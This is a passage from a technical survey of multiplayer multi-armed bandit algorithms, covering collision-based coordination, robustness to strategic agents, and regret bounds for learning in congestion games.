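If agents can share what they know, only one of them has to explore. Wang, Proutiere and colleagues (2020) built the algorithm DPE1 (decentralised parsimonious exploration) on this idea in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits*. After an initial phase that assigns ranks, the agent with rank 1 becomes the leader. The other agents, the followers, rotate over the N resources the leader currently estimates to be best and ignore their own rewards.

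The leader takes part in the rotation. When its turn comes on the worst of the N resources, it sometimes tries a resource outside the group instead, if that resource's kl-UCB index is high enough to place it in the group. In the nine-channel example, the leader gives up a turn on the channel with mean 0.4 to try the one with mean 0.3. Each such try loses 0.1 on average and causes no collisions. This equals the loss per try in the controller's bound, and kl-UCB also keeps the number of tries to the minimum.

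The leader contacts the followers only when its list of the N best resources changes. Since agents in the rotation never collide, a follower can treat an unexpected collision as a signal that a message is coming. As the leader's estimates improve, the list stops changing. An earlier version of the work, *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), shows that the expected number of communication rounds is finite even if the run never ends.

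For very long runs, DPE1's regret therefore equals the controller's lower bound, including the constant in front of log T. The result requires visible collisions and a gap between the worst good resource and the best bad one. The smaller the gap, the more often the leader's list changes at first. The theorem also assumes that followers obey the leader even when it is against their own interest.

### The supposed price of decentralisation

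Before these algorithms, researchers believed that agents without a controller had to lose much more than agents with one. Liu and Zhao published a lower bound on the loss in 2010, and Besson and Kaufmann replaced it with a higher one that, for N agents, is N times the bound with a controller. They suggested that this factor of N was the "price of decentralized learning". For six agents on the nine channels, the bound with a controller is 8.1 × log T, Liu and Zhao's is 15 × log T, and Besson and Kaufmann's is 49 × log T.

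The factor N is plausible because each agent must learn for itself which resources are bad. In the example, six agents would each try the channel with mean 0.3 about 426 times in 10,000 rounds, whereas a controller would need about 426 tries in total. Besson and Kaufmann worried that the bound might be too low because it didn't count losses from collisions.

The lower bound on regret was too high because its proofs overlooked what agents can learn from collisions. The SIC-MMAB algorithm met the conditions of both theorems, yet its regret from exploration did not contain the factor N. *SIC-MMAB* identifies a mistake in each proof. Liu and Zhao had assumed that agents do best if they never collide, which is false if a collision can carry information worth more than the lost reward. Besson and Kaufmann handled a conditional expectation incorrectly and so set to zero a term that measures what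 agents learn from collisions.

Besson and Kaufmann corrected the claim in 2019. Boursier and Perchet report that the factor N applies only to agents that do not use collision information. Such agents can also attain the bound. Boursier and Perchet adapted DPE1 so that every agent explores for itself, and the adapted version's regret is N times the controller's in the long run. Selfish UCB cannot pool data either, so even selfish agents that never get stuck should be expected to repeat one another's exploration.

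### When agents cannot see collisions

When players can see collisions, they can send one bit in one round. Under no-sensing feedback, sending a bit takes about log T divided by the channel's mean, where T is the number of rounds in the run. For a run of a million rounds, this is about 17 rounds on a channel with mean 0.8 and about 138 on a channel with mean 0.1.

*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) gave the first guarantees for agents that cannot observe collisions. The agents spread out by playing Musical Chairs, and each treats a reward as a sign that a resource is free. They must know N and a lower bound on the mean reward of the worst of the N best resources, because when a resource almost never gives a reward, an agent cannot tell whether it was unlucky or the resource was occupied.

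Huang and colleagues avoid this by sending all signals on one good channel, but the agents must first agree on that channel before they can communicate. They choose it by veto. Each agent samples the channels at random and approves those whose average reward is above a threshold, which drops each phase until a channel passes. The agents then test the channels one at a time. An agent that does not approve of the channel under test selects it in every round of the test, while the others keep choosing at random. Even one objector prevents everyone else from getting a reward on that channel, so an approving agent that gets a single reward there knows that everyone approves. With high probability, all agents finish in the same round with the same channel, whose mean reward is at least an eighth of the best channel's.

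The agents then use this channel to assign ranks. They divide time into blocks of K rounds and play Musical Chairs over the positions in the block, so each agent looks for a free time slot instead of a free channel. After that, a leader collects estimates and sends back decisions, as in the later versions of SIC-MMAB.

A good channel needs fewer rounds per bit, but each round spent signalling loses more reward. These effects cancel, so sending a bit loses reward of order log T whatever the channel's quality. With visible collisions, the reward lost to signalling becomes negligible over a long run compared with that lost to exploration, but here both grow with log T. In the bound of Huang and colleagues, the signalling term is KN² × log T multiplied by a factor that increases slowly as the gap between good and bad resources shrinks. For six agents on the nine channels, KN² is 324, while the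 exploration term multiplies log T by only 18. Constant factors could change this ratio, and exploration dominates if the gap is very small.

Huang and colleagues say they do not know whether agents can reach the controller's bound without seeing collisions. *Meet Me at the Arm* cites a 2022 result by Liu and Sellke showing that, in any case, agents cannot achieve regret proportional to 1/Δ without communicating in some way.

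### When agents value resources differently

If a channel's quality depends on an agent's location, the best allocation depends on which agent uses which channel. A controller then has to learn a separate value for each agent on each channel. With six agents and nine channels, that means 54 values instead of nine, and there are 60,480 ways to give each agent its own channel.

Agents could try to improve an allocation by swapping. In algorithms by Avner and Mannor and by Darak and Hanawal, an agent asks the one on its favourite resource to trade places, and if that agent refuses, it asks for its second choice. This ends in a Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning that no swap or move to a free resource would leave everyone involved at least as well off. Such an allocation can still be very poor. Boursier and Perchet illustrate this with two agents and two resources. Values like these produce their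 result, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Resource A | Resource B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | ε | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | ε |

Suppose agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is on B. Each gets ε, so welfare is 2ε. Agent 1 would gain from a swap, but agent 2 would get nothing on A, so the allocation is Pareto-optimal. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because the two would collide if agent 1 moved to B without a swap. Welfare after a swap would be 1, so the price of anarchy is 1/(2ε). This is 50 for ε = 0.01 and grows without bound as ε shrinks.

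The same example shows why agents need to exchange how much they value each resource, not just their rankings. Both agents prefer B to A. If agent 2 were the one that valued B at 1, the rankings would be the same, but the best allocation would give B to agent 2.

Game of Thrones finds the best allocation through the agents' moods, without sending these values explicitly. Agents that can see collisions can instead send them in binary. *A Practical Algorithm for Multiplayer Bandits when Arm Means Vary Among Players* describes such a method, in which agents test pairs of one agent and one resource rather than whole allocations, and drop a pair once they are sure it is not part of the best allocation. Regret grows only slightly faster than log T. Shi and others later shortened the messages by having agents send only the change in an estimate since the last message. This takes a fixed number of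 bits on average, while the full estimate needs more bits each time. Their algorithm, BEACON, matches the guarantee of a standard centralised method up to logarithmic factors in K.

### Resources with room for several agents

If a resource can serve several agents at once, giving each agent a separate resource wastes capacity. Agents then have to learn how many of them each resource can serve, and they can do so only by deliberately crowding onto it.

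In *Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Finite Shareable Resources Arms*, Wang, Xie and Lui propose a model in which agents beyond a resource's capacity add nothing to its total output. Agents see their resource's total reward and, depending on which of two kinds of feedback they get, either how many others are on the resource or only whether they are sharing it.

If agents can see the load, they first all go to the same resource, and each learns the number of agents, N, from the load. A leader then explores as in DPE1 but also measures capacities. When few agents use a resource, its reward divided by the load gives the value per unit. From time to time, all agents use it together to measure its maximum output. If a unit is worth 0.5 and the full group gets 1.5, the capacity is three. To send a message, the leader stays on a resource when it should have moved on, and the followers notice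 that the load is higher than expected.

This announcement does not work if agents see only whether they are sharing a resource, because they often share anyway. Wang, Xie and Lui's second algorithm therefore sends messages on a fixed schedule, as SIC-MMAB does. Both algorithms have logarithmic regret. In simulations with nine resources and six agents, the version in which agents see the load had much lower regret, except when the resources' values were almost equal.

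Another simulation had 18 phones choosing among two fast 5G stations and 18 slower 4G stations. At first, phones that picked the station with the highest average reward did better than phones following the scheduled protocol. In the simulation's data, the two 5G stations have room for 17 phones and provide about 98% of the best possible welfare, so a rule that finds them quickly does well. In the long run, the phones following the protocol did better.

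*Meet Me at the Arm* (2025) studies a harder version of the problem, in which all agents on an overcrowded resource get nothing and each agent sees only its own reward. The paper's algorithm, A-CAPELLA, requires each agent to know N, a common protocol and its own number. The agents test every resource in groups of one, two, three and so on. If a group of three ever gets a reward, the resource has room for at least three.

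Agent 1 acts as coordinator and sends signals by overloading a good resource. Suppose the resource has room for two. Two listeners use it together for a fixed number of rounds, and the coordinator either joins them or stays away. If it joins, all three agents get nothing. On a resource with mean reward 0.8, the chance that a listener gets ten zeros in a row by chance alone is one in ten million, so the listeners can rely on the signal. If the best resources have room for everyone, the agents drop the protocol and run ordinary UCB on them, since sharing does no harm.

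The paper tested A-CAPELLA over 100 runs with four agents and five resources. Each resource had room for two agents, and the gap between the resources' means was 0.5. After about 400,000 rounds, Selfish UCB had clearly higher average regret than A-CAPELLA, and its results varied much more from run to run. A-CAPELLA also had lower regret than EXP3 after about 600,000 rounds. In this test, every pure equilibrium is a best allocation, because an agent on an overloaded or inferior resource can always gain by moving to a free place on a better one. The selfish agents' lasting losses therefore came from learning.

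The paper attributes the failures of Selfish UCB to the trap of identical records. That would not explain a failure of Trinh and Combes's randomised version, another of the baselines, because it escapes this trap. The test also covered only one problem, with a large gap that makes the best resources easy to identify. The delay matters in practice because, at one round per second, A-CAPELLA would need more than four days to show a clear advantage over Selfish UCB.

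### Why real networks are a poor fit

DPE1 matches a controller's performance in theory, but Boursier and Perchet call current algorithms, including their own, "far from applicable" in real networks. They argue that a model is too simple if nobody would want to use its best algorithms.

Their main objection is that agents can send bits through collisions only if they start together, count rounds together and are active in every round. The device in Rennes sends one message every two hours, and at that rate the 1,080 rounds of signalling in the SIC-MMAB example would take 90 days. In some modern networks, a collision only slows down the transmission, so a receiver cannot easily recognise it as a signal.

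Agents also come and go. One remedy is to divide the run into periods and restart the algorithm in each, so that an arrival or departure disrupts only one period. But the agents need a common clock and some idea of how many arrivals and departures to expect, and they lose reward to exploration again in every period.

*SIC-MMAB* itself concludes that researchers should stop assuming a common start. It offers a second algorithm, DYN-MMAB, for agents that arrive at different times, see only their own rewards and do not signal to each other. A new agent chooses channels at random until it is confident which free channel is best. Collisions with other exploring agents do not change the ranking, because they reduce the average reward of every free channel by the same factor. With six agents exploring nine channels, for example, channels with means of 0.9 and 0.8 appear to have means of 0.50 and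 0.44. A channel where another agent has settled gives no reward, and the new agent rules it out after enough zeros in a row. Once the agent has identified the best free channel, it tries that channel until it gets a reward, then stays there permanently.

The regret of DYN-MMAB is logarithmic, but the bound depends on the inverse square of the smallest gap between neighbouring means among the N + 1 best channels. When two good channels are nearly equal, agents may therefore explore for a very long time to decide between them, although the choice hardly matters. The guarantee also assumes that no agent leaves. Settled agents never look for a better channel, so if an agent on a good channel leaves, that channel stays empty until a newcomer finds it.

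## Whether self-interested agents would follow a coordination scheme

SIC-MMAB, DPE1 and the other coordinated schemes assume that every agent follows the protocol. A strategic agent, however, knows which rule the others follow and departs from it whenever that raises its own reward. This differs from an agent running selfish UCB, which is selfish only in that it ignores the other agents.

Selfish UCB does not protect against a strategic agent. In the collision model, such an agent can transmit on the best channel in every round. The other agents collide with it whenever they try that channel and receive no reward, so they soon try it only rarely and the strategic agent has it mostly to itself.

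### What one agent can gain

Suppose two agents share three channels with means 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. If they play Musical Chairs on the two best channels, each has an even chance of getting the better one and an expected reward of 0.7 per round. A strategic agent can instead go straight to the 0.9 channel and stay there despite collisions. The other agent keeps looking until it settles on the free 0.5 channel. Welfare is 1.4 either way, so system regret does not reveal the deviation.

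False signals can lower welfare too. Suppose two agents average their estimates, and one reports that the 0.9 channel never works and the 0.4 channel always does. The averages are then 0.45 for the best channel, 0.5 for the second and 0.7 for the worst. The honest agent drops the best channel, so the deviator uses it alone and gets 0.9 per round, while the honest agent gets at most 0.5.

With three or more agents, a deviator can also tamper with messages between the others. Since a collision stands for 1 in SIC-MMAB, any agent can turn a 0 into a 1 by colliding with the receiver, who cannot tell which agent caused the collision.

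*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) presented the first algorithms with logarithmic regret that withstand self-interested agents. Earlier work had considered only jammers, which try to hurt the group regardless of their own reward. Protection against jammers can help a strategic agent, because it requires the others to abandon a channel under attack. The strategic agent can then pose as a jammer and keep the best channel. To deter it, the others have to keep using that channel.

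### An approximate equilibrium of the whole run

The equilibria discussed so far concern the choice of a resource in one round, whereas Boursier and Perchet consider the choice of a rule for all T rounds. A scheme is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected total reward by more than ε by switching to another rule while the rest follow the scheme. If ε grows more slowly than T, the possible gain per round approaches zero as T grows. Under Musical Chairs, the possible gain per round does not approach zero, because the deviator in the example gains 0.2 in every round.

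Stability also limits what a spiteful agent can do. A scheme is (α, ε)-stable if an agent that causes another agent to lose l must itself lose at least αl − ε.

Their first algorithm, Selfish-Robust MMAB, is for agents that see both their own reward and whether their channel works. An agent that receives nothing from a working channel knows that it collided. The agents estimate N from collisions, obtain ranks through Musical Chairs, and then take turns on the channels, with each agent cycling through the N channels it thinks best. An agent occasionally gives up its turn on the worst of these to explore another channel.

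Taking turns removes the reward for grabbing the better channel. If the other agent alternates between the 0.9 and 0.5 channels, a deviator that stays on the 0.9 channel has it alone only half the time. It gets 0.45 per round on average, less than the 0.7 from following the scheme. The agents also can't misreport their estimates, because they don't send any.

A deviator could still try to distort the count of agents. Suppose three agents share channels with means 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and one stays on the best channel while the other two choose at random. An honest agent collides every time it uses the best channel and a third of the time on each of the others. The average over the three channels is 5/9, the same as if everyone chose at random, so the honest agent still concludes that N is 3. This estimate is correct only if every channel has equal weight in the average. Agents notice collisions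 only when a channel works, so a single pooled count would give good channels more weight. The honest agent would then measure a collision rate of 73% and estimate that there are four agents.

The system regret of Selfish-Robust MMAB is at most N times the controller's lower bound, plus a term of order (NK³ / μ_min) log T, where μ_min is the lowest channel mean. For six agents on the nine channels with means from 0.1 to 0.9, the first term is 49 log T. The second term, which comes from estimating N and assigning ranks, has a coefficient of about 44,000, up to a constant factor.

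The bound on what a deviator can gain also grows with log T, and it is also loose. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 90,000 units for a million rounds in this example, where an honest agent earns up to 650,000. The bound is therefore small relative to earnings only in very long runs. It holds even for a deviator that knows all the means in advance, and a real one would gain less. The stability factor α is the lowest mean among the good channels divided by the highest, here 0.44, so an agent must give up almost half as much reward as it makes others lose.

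### Punishing a culprit nobody can identify

If agents always see collisions, they can pool their data, which lowers regret but brings back the risk of false signals. Boursier and Perchet's second algorithm, SIC-GT, adds safeguards to SIC-MMAB. In one of them, the receiver of a message sends it back to the sender. Suppose the sender transmits 5, which is 1, 0, 1, 0 starting with the lowest bit, and a deviating agent turns the last bit into a 1. The receiver gets 13 and returns it. During the return, the deviator can turn more 0s into 1s by causing collisions but cannot turn a 1 into a 0, so the sender gets back a number other than 5 and knows that someone interfered.

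Repetition does not expose an agent that lies about its own data, so SIC-GT discards the highest and lowest estimates for each channel before averaging the rest. If five agents report 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0, the middle three average 0.89. The method needs at least three agents. Two leaders compare the data they receive, so that no single agent can gain by becoming the leader.

If any agent detects interference, all agents start a punishment that lasts for the rest of the run, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Since nobody knows who caused the interference, the punishment has to make every channel unattractive. Choosing channels uniformly at random may not be enough. With three agents and channel means of 0.9, 0.15 and 0.05, cooperation gives each agent 0.37 per round, but a deviator who stays on the best channel would get 0.40 while the other two choose at random.

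The punishers therefore crowd the better channels more. Let μ̄ be an agent's average reward under cooperation. Each punisher uses channel k with a probability of at least

1 − (a μ̄ / μₖ)^(1/(N−1)), where a = (1 − 1/K)ᴺ⁻¹

or zero if this is negative. With accurate estimates, a deviator then gets no more than a μ̄ on any channel. For three agents on three channels, a is 4/9. If the means are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, each punisher chooses the best channel at least 50% of the time and the second at least 33%. The deviator's reward falls from 0.50 to at most 0.22 per round.

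This punishment hurts everyone. If the punishers spend their remaining rounds on the worst channel and the deviator stays on the best, each punisher gets only 0.12. Welfare drops from 1.5 to 0.47, and the honest agents lose more than the deviator. In theory, agents never carry out the punishment because the threat keeps them all honest. In a real network, one misread bit could start a permanent punishment even if no agent deviated.

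The threat is also hard to believe, because a punisher in this example could raise its reward from 0.12 to 0.33 by giving up the punishment and settling on the 0.5 channel. A Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent expects, at the start, to gain by deviating. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires that following the scheme is in each agent's interest after every possible history, including those in which an agent has cheated. Boursier and Perchet leave this stronger condition to future work.

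As long as all agents cooperate, SIC-GT loses little compared with a controller in the long run. Its regret is at most of order

Σ over bad channels log T / (m − μₖ) + NK² log T

plus a signalling term that grows more slowly than log T. Here m is again the mean of the worst good channel. The exploration term no longer contains the factor N. For six agents on nine channels, its coefficient is 18, while NK² is 486, again up to constant factors. A deviator's possible gain is also logarithmic in T. Like SIC-MMAB, SIC-GT needs agents that are active in every round. For agents with different activity rates, Arroues-Paykin and colleagues describe decentralised learning as a major open challenge, partly because such agents no longer play symmetric roles when they exchange information.

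Punishment is simpler when agents can identify and exclude a cheater. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, study agents that face the same bandit problem without congestion, where each is tempted to let the others explore. In their scheme, agents must prove which option they chose before any results are shared, and only those that followed the plan receive the others' results. A cheater must learn alone from then on, while the rest keep cooperating. An extension of the scheme is subgame perfect. On a shared channel, however, an excluded agent could still cause collisions.

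### Two impossibility results

Boursier and Perchet prove that without sensing, no scheme can have both regret and ε that grow more slowly than T on every problem. The proof uses a deviator that always stays on the best channel. The others receive nothing there, just as they would if the channel never worked and there were one agent fewer. A scheme with low regret must almost entirely abandon a channel that never works. Since the agents cannot distinguish the two cases, they must also abandon the best channel to the deviator. The result applies to the protocol of Huang and colleagues, which has logarithmic regret if everyone follows it. The proof relies on agents not knowing N, since otherwise they could detect the deviator by noticing that one agent is missing from the remaining channels.

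The other result is about agents that value channels differently, and it holds even if they see collisions. The table gives an example with two agents.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The best allocation puts agent 1 on B and agent 2 on A, for a welfare of 1.3. But agent 1 can behave as if A were worth 1 to it and B nothing. A scheme that finds the best allocation for these pretended values gives agent 1 A, which raises its true reward from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers welfare to 0.6. Checking messages does not help, because no message reveals what an agent truly values.

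Boursier and Perchet therefore replace the best allocation with a lower benchmark, random serial dictatorship. The agents choose in random order, and each takes its favourite among the channels still free. Lying cannot get an agent a better channel. In the example, welfare is 0.6 if agent 1 chooses first and 1.3 if agent 2 does, an average of 0.95. In general, if values are at most 1, expected welfare is at least (W*)²/(eN), where e is about 2.72. For ten agents whose best possible welfare is 5, that guarantees only 0.9. No other rule under which agents do best by being honest can guarantee more than e times as much.

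The algorithm for this case, RSD-GT, rotates the order in which agents choose, so that no agent gains by seizing a particular rank. Its regret relative to the new benchmark is at most of order NK log T/Δ² + NK² log T, where Δ is the smallest gap between neighbouring values in any agent's ranking. It also relies on collective punishment, which works only if the agents' values are similar, because the punishers have to know which channels an unknown culprit would want. For six agents on nine channels, all agents' values for a given channel must be within about 15% of a common figure.

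### Strategic agents on resources they can share

With equal sharing, a scheme can work without punishment by never requiring agents to act against their interests. Xu and colleagues' SMAA algorithm takes this approach. Each agent estimates the resources' values and calculates how many agents would use each one at equilibrium. The agents then take turns in those places. With three agents and resources worth 1, 0.4 and 0.2, two agents use the first resource and one uses the second. The agent on the second gets 0.4 and would get only about 0.33 by moving to the first, because three agents would then share it.

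If all agents run SMAA, each has regret of order log T, and no agent can gain more than that order by deviating. But the equilibrium is wasteful, with welfare of 1.4 instead of 1.6. The agents must see the total reward of their resource, know N and have different ranks. They can learn N and obtain ranks if there are at least as many resources as agents and collisions are visible. Convergence can be slow. In simulations with eight agents on 25 resources, they were out of equilibrium in 14% of the first 500,000 rounds.

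Agents may get unequal shares of a resource. In *PPA-Game*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), each agent's share depends on its weight, much as a popular video creator attracts more of the audience for a topic. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium, but the researchers found only one among 20 million random games. Others have several equilibria. With resources worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and agents with weights 1, 3/8 and 1/4, one equilibrium has a welfare of 1.2 and another 1.0. If a pure equilibrium exists, the price of anarchy has the same upper bound as with equal shares. The paper's learning algorithm steers agents towards the best equilibrium, with individual regret only slightly above log T if everyone follows it.

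Li and Duan (2025), in *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, study strategic agents that plan ahead and may lie about what they have observed. When several agents choose the same resource, one of them at random gets the whole reward, so they share it equally on average. Li and Duan found that with N agents, the best policy can earn up to N times as much as selfish play, although the price of anarchy is always below 2 when the resources' values are known. In their worst case, all agents start out believing that one resource is more than N times as good as the others, and they care almost only about immediate rewards. They never discover that the other resources are nearly as good, and this failure to learn causes most of the loss. In a milder simulation with ten patient agents, the best policy earned about twice as much as selfish play.

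Li and Duan prove that a planner cannot put a finite limit on the worst-case ratio just by controlling what agents know, so they add payments. Suppose two agents share a resource worth 1 equally while another worth 0.4 is unused. The planner charges one agent 0.5 for sole use of the first resource and pays the other 0.1 to move to the second. Each agent still ends up with 0.5, and the planner keeps the gain of 0.4. A large fine deters agents from ignoring the planner's recommendation. The scheme is coordinated allocation with enforcement, because the planner must observe all choices and collect money.

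### One agent against opponents it cannot predict

An agent may not know whether the others are cooperative, selfish or hostile. Wijewardena and Neely (2024), in *Multi-Player Resource-Sharing Games with Fair Reward Allocation*, ask how much it can secure in any case. The resources' rewards are split equally, and the agent picks resource k with probability pₖ. If xₖ other agents use that resource, its expected reward is

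Σₖ pₖ μₖ / (1 + xₖ)

The agent chooses the probabilities that make this as high as possible when the others position themselves to make it as low as possible.

With one opponent and resources worth 1 and 0.8, a cautious agent should choose the better resource 44% of the time and the weaker one 56%. It favours the weaker resource because an opponent can reduce its reward more on the better one. Its expected reward is then 0.67 whichever resource the opponent uses. Two agents that both play this way get 0.67 each, although they would average 0.9 on separate resources. Using separate resources is also an equilibrium, so cautious agents earn less here than ordinary selfish agents that settle into it.

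The agent can learn these probabilities without knowing the resources' values. *Online Multi-player Resource-Sharing Games with Bandit Feedback* (Wijewardena and Neely, 2025) gives an algorithm that first tries every resource and then keeps a UCB estimate of each one's value. In every round, it calculates which opponent positions would hurt the agent most if these estimates were right, then shifts the agent's probabilities slightly towards resources that would pay more against those positions. Over T rounds, the agent's total worst-case reward falls short of the optimum by at most order √T log T. The 2024 version has a bound of order √(T log T) but requires T in advance.

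Low individual regret guarantees a minimum average reward whatever the opponents do, although Wijewardena and Neely argue that algorithms for adversarial bandits cannot provide such a guarantee. In the two-resource example, if the opponent uses the better resource in a share q of rounds, always choosing that resource gives an average reward of 1 − 0.5q, and always choosing the other gives 0.4 + 0.4q. For every q, at least one of these is 2/3 or more. An agent with individual regret of order √T therefore averages at least 2/3 in the long run, and it can do better if the opponent is predictable. The new algorithm's guarantee is stricter because it applies to the probabilities the agent uses in each round, as if opponents always responded to them in the most damaging way.

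The table compares the guaranteed reward with agents' average reward at a pure equilibrium and in a coordinated group that takes turns in the best allocation. All figures assume that the agents know the values.

| Agents | Values of the resources | Guaranteed | Equilibrium | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 6.1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.92 |

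The last row uses values from one of Wijewardena and Neely's simulations. A fifth of the best resource is worth more than any other resource, so a cautious agent always chooses the best one, as selfish agents do. In the first row, the gap between 0.67 and 0.90 adds up to 233,000 units per agent over a million rounds. The shortfall from learning is on the order of 14,000 units, ignoring constant factors, so most of the difference comes from the cautious objective.

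The guaranteed reward also measures how severely a group can punish one member, as Wijewardena and Neely point out. In the second row, an agent whose turn it is on the resource worth 0.2 could join the best one and get 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If the other two then punished it as hard as possible, it would get 0.36 per round instead of 0.53, and two rounds would cancel the gain. The punishers would average between 0.35 and 0.52, depending on where the deviator went, so they can lose much less by punishing than in the collision model. However, they would need to coordinate their random choices to punish this hard.

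## Learning rules that converge to equilibrium

An agent with low individual regret is guaranteed a minimum average reward, whoever its opponents are. If all agents in a congestion game have low regret, their total cost is also bounded, and under some learning rules they converge to an equilibrium. Selfish UCB has neither guarantee. Most of this research uses costs, such as travel times, so lower numbers are better in most examples below.

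### A limit on total cost

In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) defined the price of total anarchy as the worst-case ratio of the average total cost when agents have low regret to the lowest possible total cost. If the cost of each resource rises linearly with its load, this ratio is 5/2, the same as the price of anarchy for pure equilibria in these games. This bound holds even if the agents' choices never converge.

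The proof compares each agent's cost with what it would have paid in its place in the best allocation. Take the simplest case, where the cost of a resource equals its load. Suppose the best allocation puts y agents on a resource, and z agents use it in a given round. Had one of those y agents used the resource in that round, while the others did what they did, it would have paid at most z + 1. For all y agents, this adds up to at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers,

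y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3) y² + (1/3) z²

Here y² is the total cost of the resource in the best allocation, because y agents pay y each, and z² is its total cost in this round. An agent with low regret pays on average no more than it would have paid by always keeping to its place in the best allocation. Adding up over all agents and resources and averaging over the rounds therefore gives

average cost ≤ 5/3 × lowest cost + 1/3 × average cost

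so the average cost is at most 5/2 of the lowest. If the agents still have some regret, the limit rises by 1.5 times the sum of their average regrets.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many proofs limiting how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best allocation are what he calls smoothness arguments. They use the equilibrium only to conclude that no agent would gain by moving to its place in the best allocation. Low regret gives the same conclusion on average over the rounds, and the rest of the proof uses an inequality that holds for every joint choice. Any limit proved this way therefore applies equally to low-regret play.

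Three drivers and six roads are enough to reach the limit of 5/2. Each driver has a short route and a long one, and the delay on a road equals the number of drivers using it.

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all drivers take their short routes, each has both roads to itself, and the trip takes 2 units of time. If all take their long routes, each A road carries two drivers and each B road carries one, so every trip takes 5. A driver who then switches to the short route raises the load to 3 on one of its roads and 2 on the other, so the trip still takes 5. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, and drivers who always use them have no regret.

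The ratio approaches 1 when each agent uses a single resource, there are far more agents than resources, and the resources' speeds are not too different. Blum and colleagues also covered the valid utility games described earlier, which include equal sharing with common values. Low-regret agents in these games get at least half of the best possible welfare, even if any number of other agents join and behave arbitrarily.

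The collision model has no such limit. Suppose two agents share channels worth 1 and 0.01, and each independently picks the better channel in 99% of rounds. An agent then earns about 0.0099 per round on either channel, so neither has a reason to change and regret is low. Their combined welfare is about 0.02 per round, compared with 1.01 if they used separate channels.

The limit also applies only to the total cost, which can be low even when one resource is badly overloaded. Blum and colleagues describe a schedule for N agents on N identical links in which the agents take turns crowding onto one link. With 100 agents, groups of five take turns on the first link while everyone else has a separate link. Each agent's cost is 5 in one round out of 20 and 1 in the others, an average of 1.2. Always using the same link would have cost any agent more, so no agent has regret. Yet the first link always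 has a load of 5, when every link could have had a load of 1. The worst load in such schedules grows with √N, much faster than at the worst equilibrium.

### Why the limit leaves out selfish UCB

Roughgarden's theorem applies whenever agents have low regret, so it covers any run of selfish UCB in which they do. But UCB's regret bound can't guarantee low regret here, because it assumes that each resource's rewards come from one fixed distribution, and this assumption fails when other agents are learning.

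Two UCB agents whose records stay identical have very high regret. They always choose the same channel, so both earn nothing, and in the long run they spend about half the rounds on each of two channels. If the channels have means of 0.9 and 0.1, either agent could have earned about 0.45 per round by staying on the better one, because the other agent was away half the time.

A hostile agent that knew a UCB agent's record could predict nearly all its choices and collide with it. Agents can prevent this by using rules for adversarial bandits, such as EXP3, to choose at random and adjust the probabilities as they learn. These rules also keep regret low among other learners, so the limit on total cost applies.

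EXP3's disadvantage is that it learns more slowly when little is changing. Its regret grows with √T, while UCB's grows with log T in stable conditions. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. This helps explain why EXP3 did worse than UCB in the simulated network of 2,000 devices, where the traffic on each channel was fairly stable.

### Multiplicative updates and the size of the step

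Agents can have low regret without settling on a fixed allocation. Roughgarden gives an example with four agents and six resources, numbered 0 to 5, where each resource's cost equals its load. In every round, the agents occupy either the three even-numbered resources or the three odd-numbered ones, with two agents sharing one of them. If they cycle through all such arrangements, each agent's average cost is 1.5, the same as if it had stayed on any one resource. No agent has any regret, although three resources are empty in every round and each agent's cost would have been 1 if they had all used separate resources.

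Stronger results are possible for specific learning rules. The best-studied rule is multiplicative weights, in which each agent keeps a probability for every resource. After each round, the agent multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller for resources with lower rewards, then rescales them to add up to 1. EXP3 is a version of this rule for agents that see only the rewards of their own choices.

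Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, proved that this rule leads to pure equilibria in almost all congestion games. The proof assumes that agents adjust their probabilities in infinitely small steps and know what every alternative would have cost. The agents' actual probabilities converge, whereas general results for low-regret play concern only averages over time.

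The case of two agents on two identical links, A and B, shows why mixed equilibria do not last under this rule. If both agents choose each link half the time, neither can gain by changing. Suppose the first agent starts to use A slightly more often. Link B becomes less congested for the second agent, which moves towards it, and this makes A still more attractive to the first. Their choices diverge until each agent has its own link.

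Real agents learn in steps, and the steps can be too large. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared two versions of the rule with a fixed step size ε between 0 and 1. The factor for a resource with cost C is

1 − εC in the linear version, and (1 − ε)^C in the exponential version

With small steps the two are nearly the same. Palaiopanos and colleagues tested a very large step, ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, on two identical links, with costs scaled to between 0 and 1. If both agents start with a 60% probability of using link A, their probabilities change as follows.

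| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential version | 60% | 36% | 70% | 24% | 81% | 16% |
| Linear version | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under the exponential version, both agents leave the crowded link at the same time and crowd the other one. Each agent's probability of choosing a given link ends up alternating between about 14% and 86%. In the original units, where cost equals load, each agent's average cost is 1.75, compared with 1.5 if both chose links uniformly at random. Each agent's regret also grows linearly, since always using one link would have given an average cost of 1.5. Keeping regret low requires a step size that shrinks over time.

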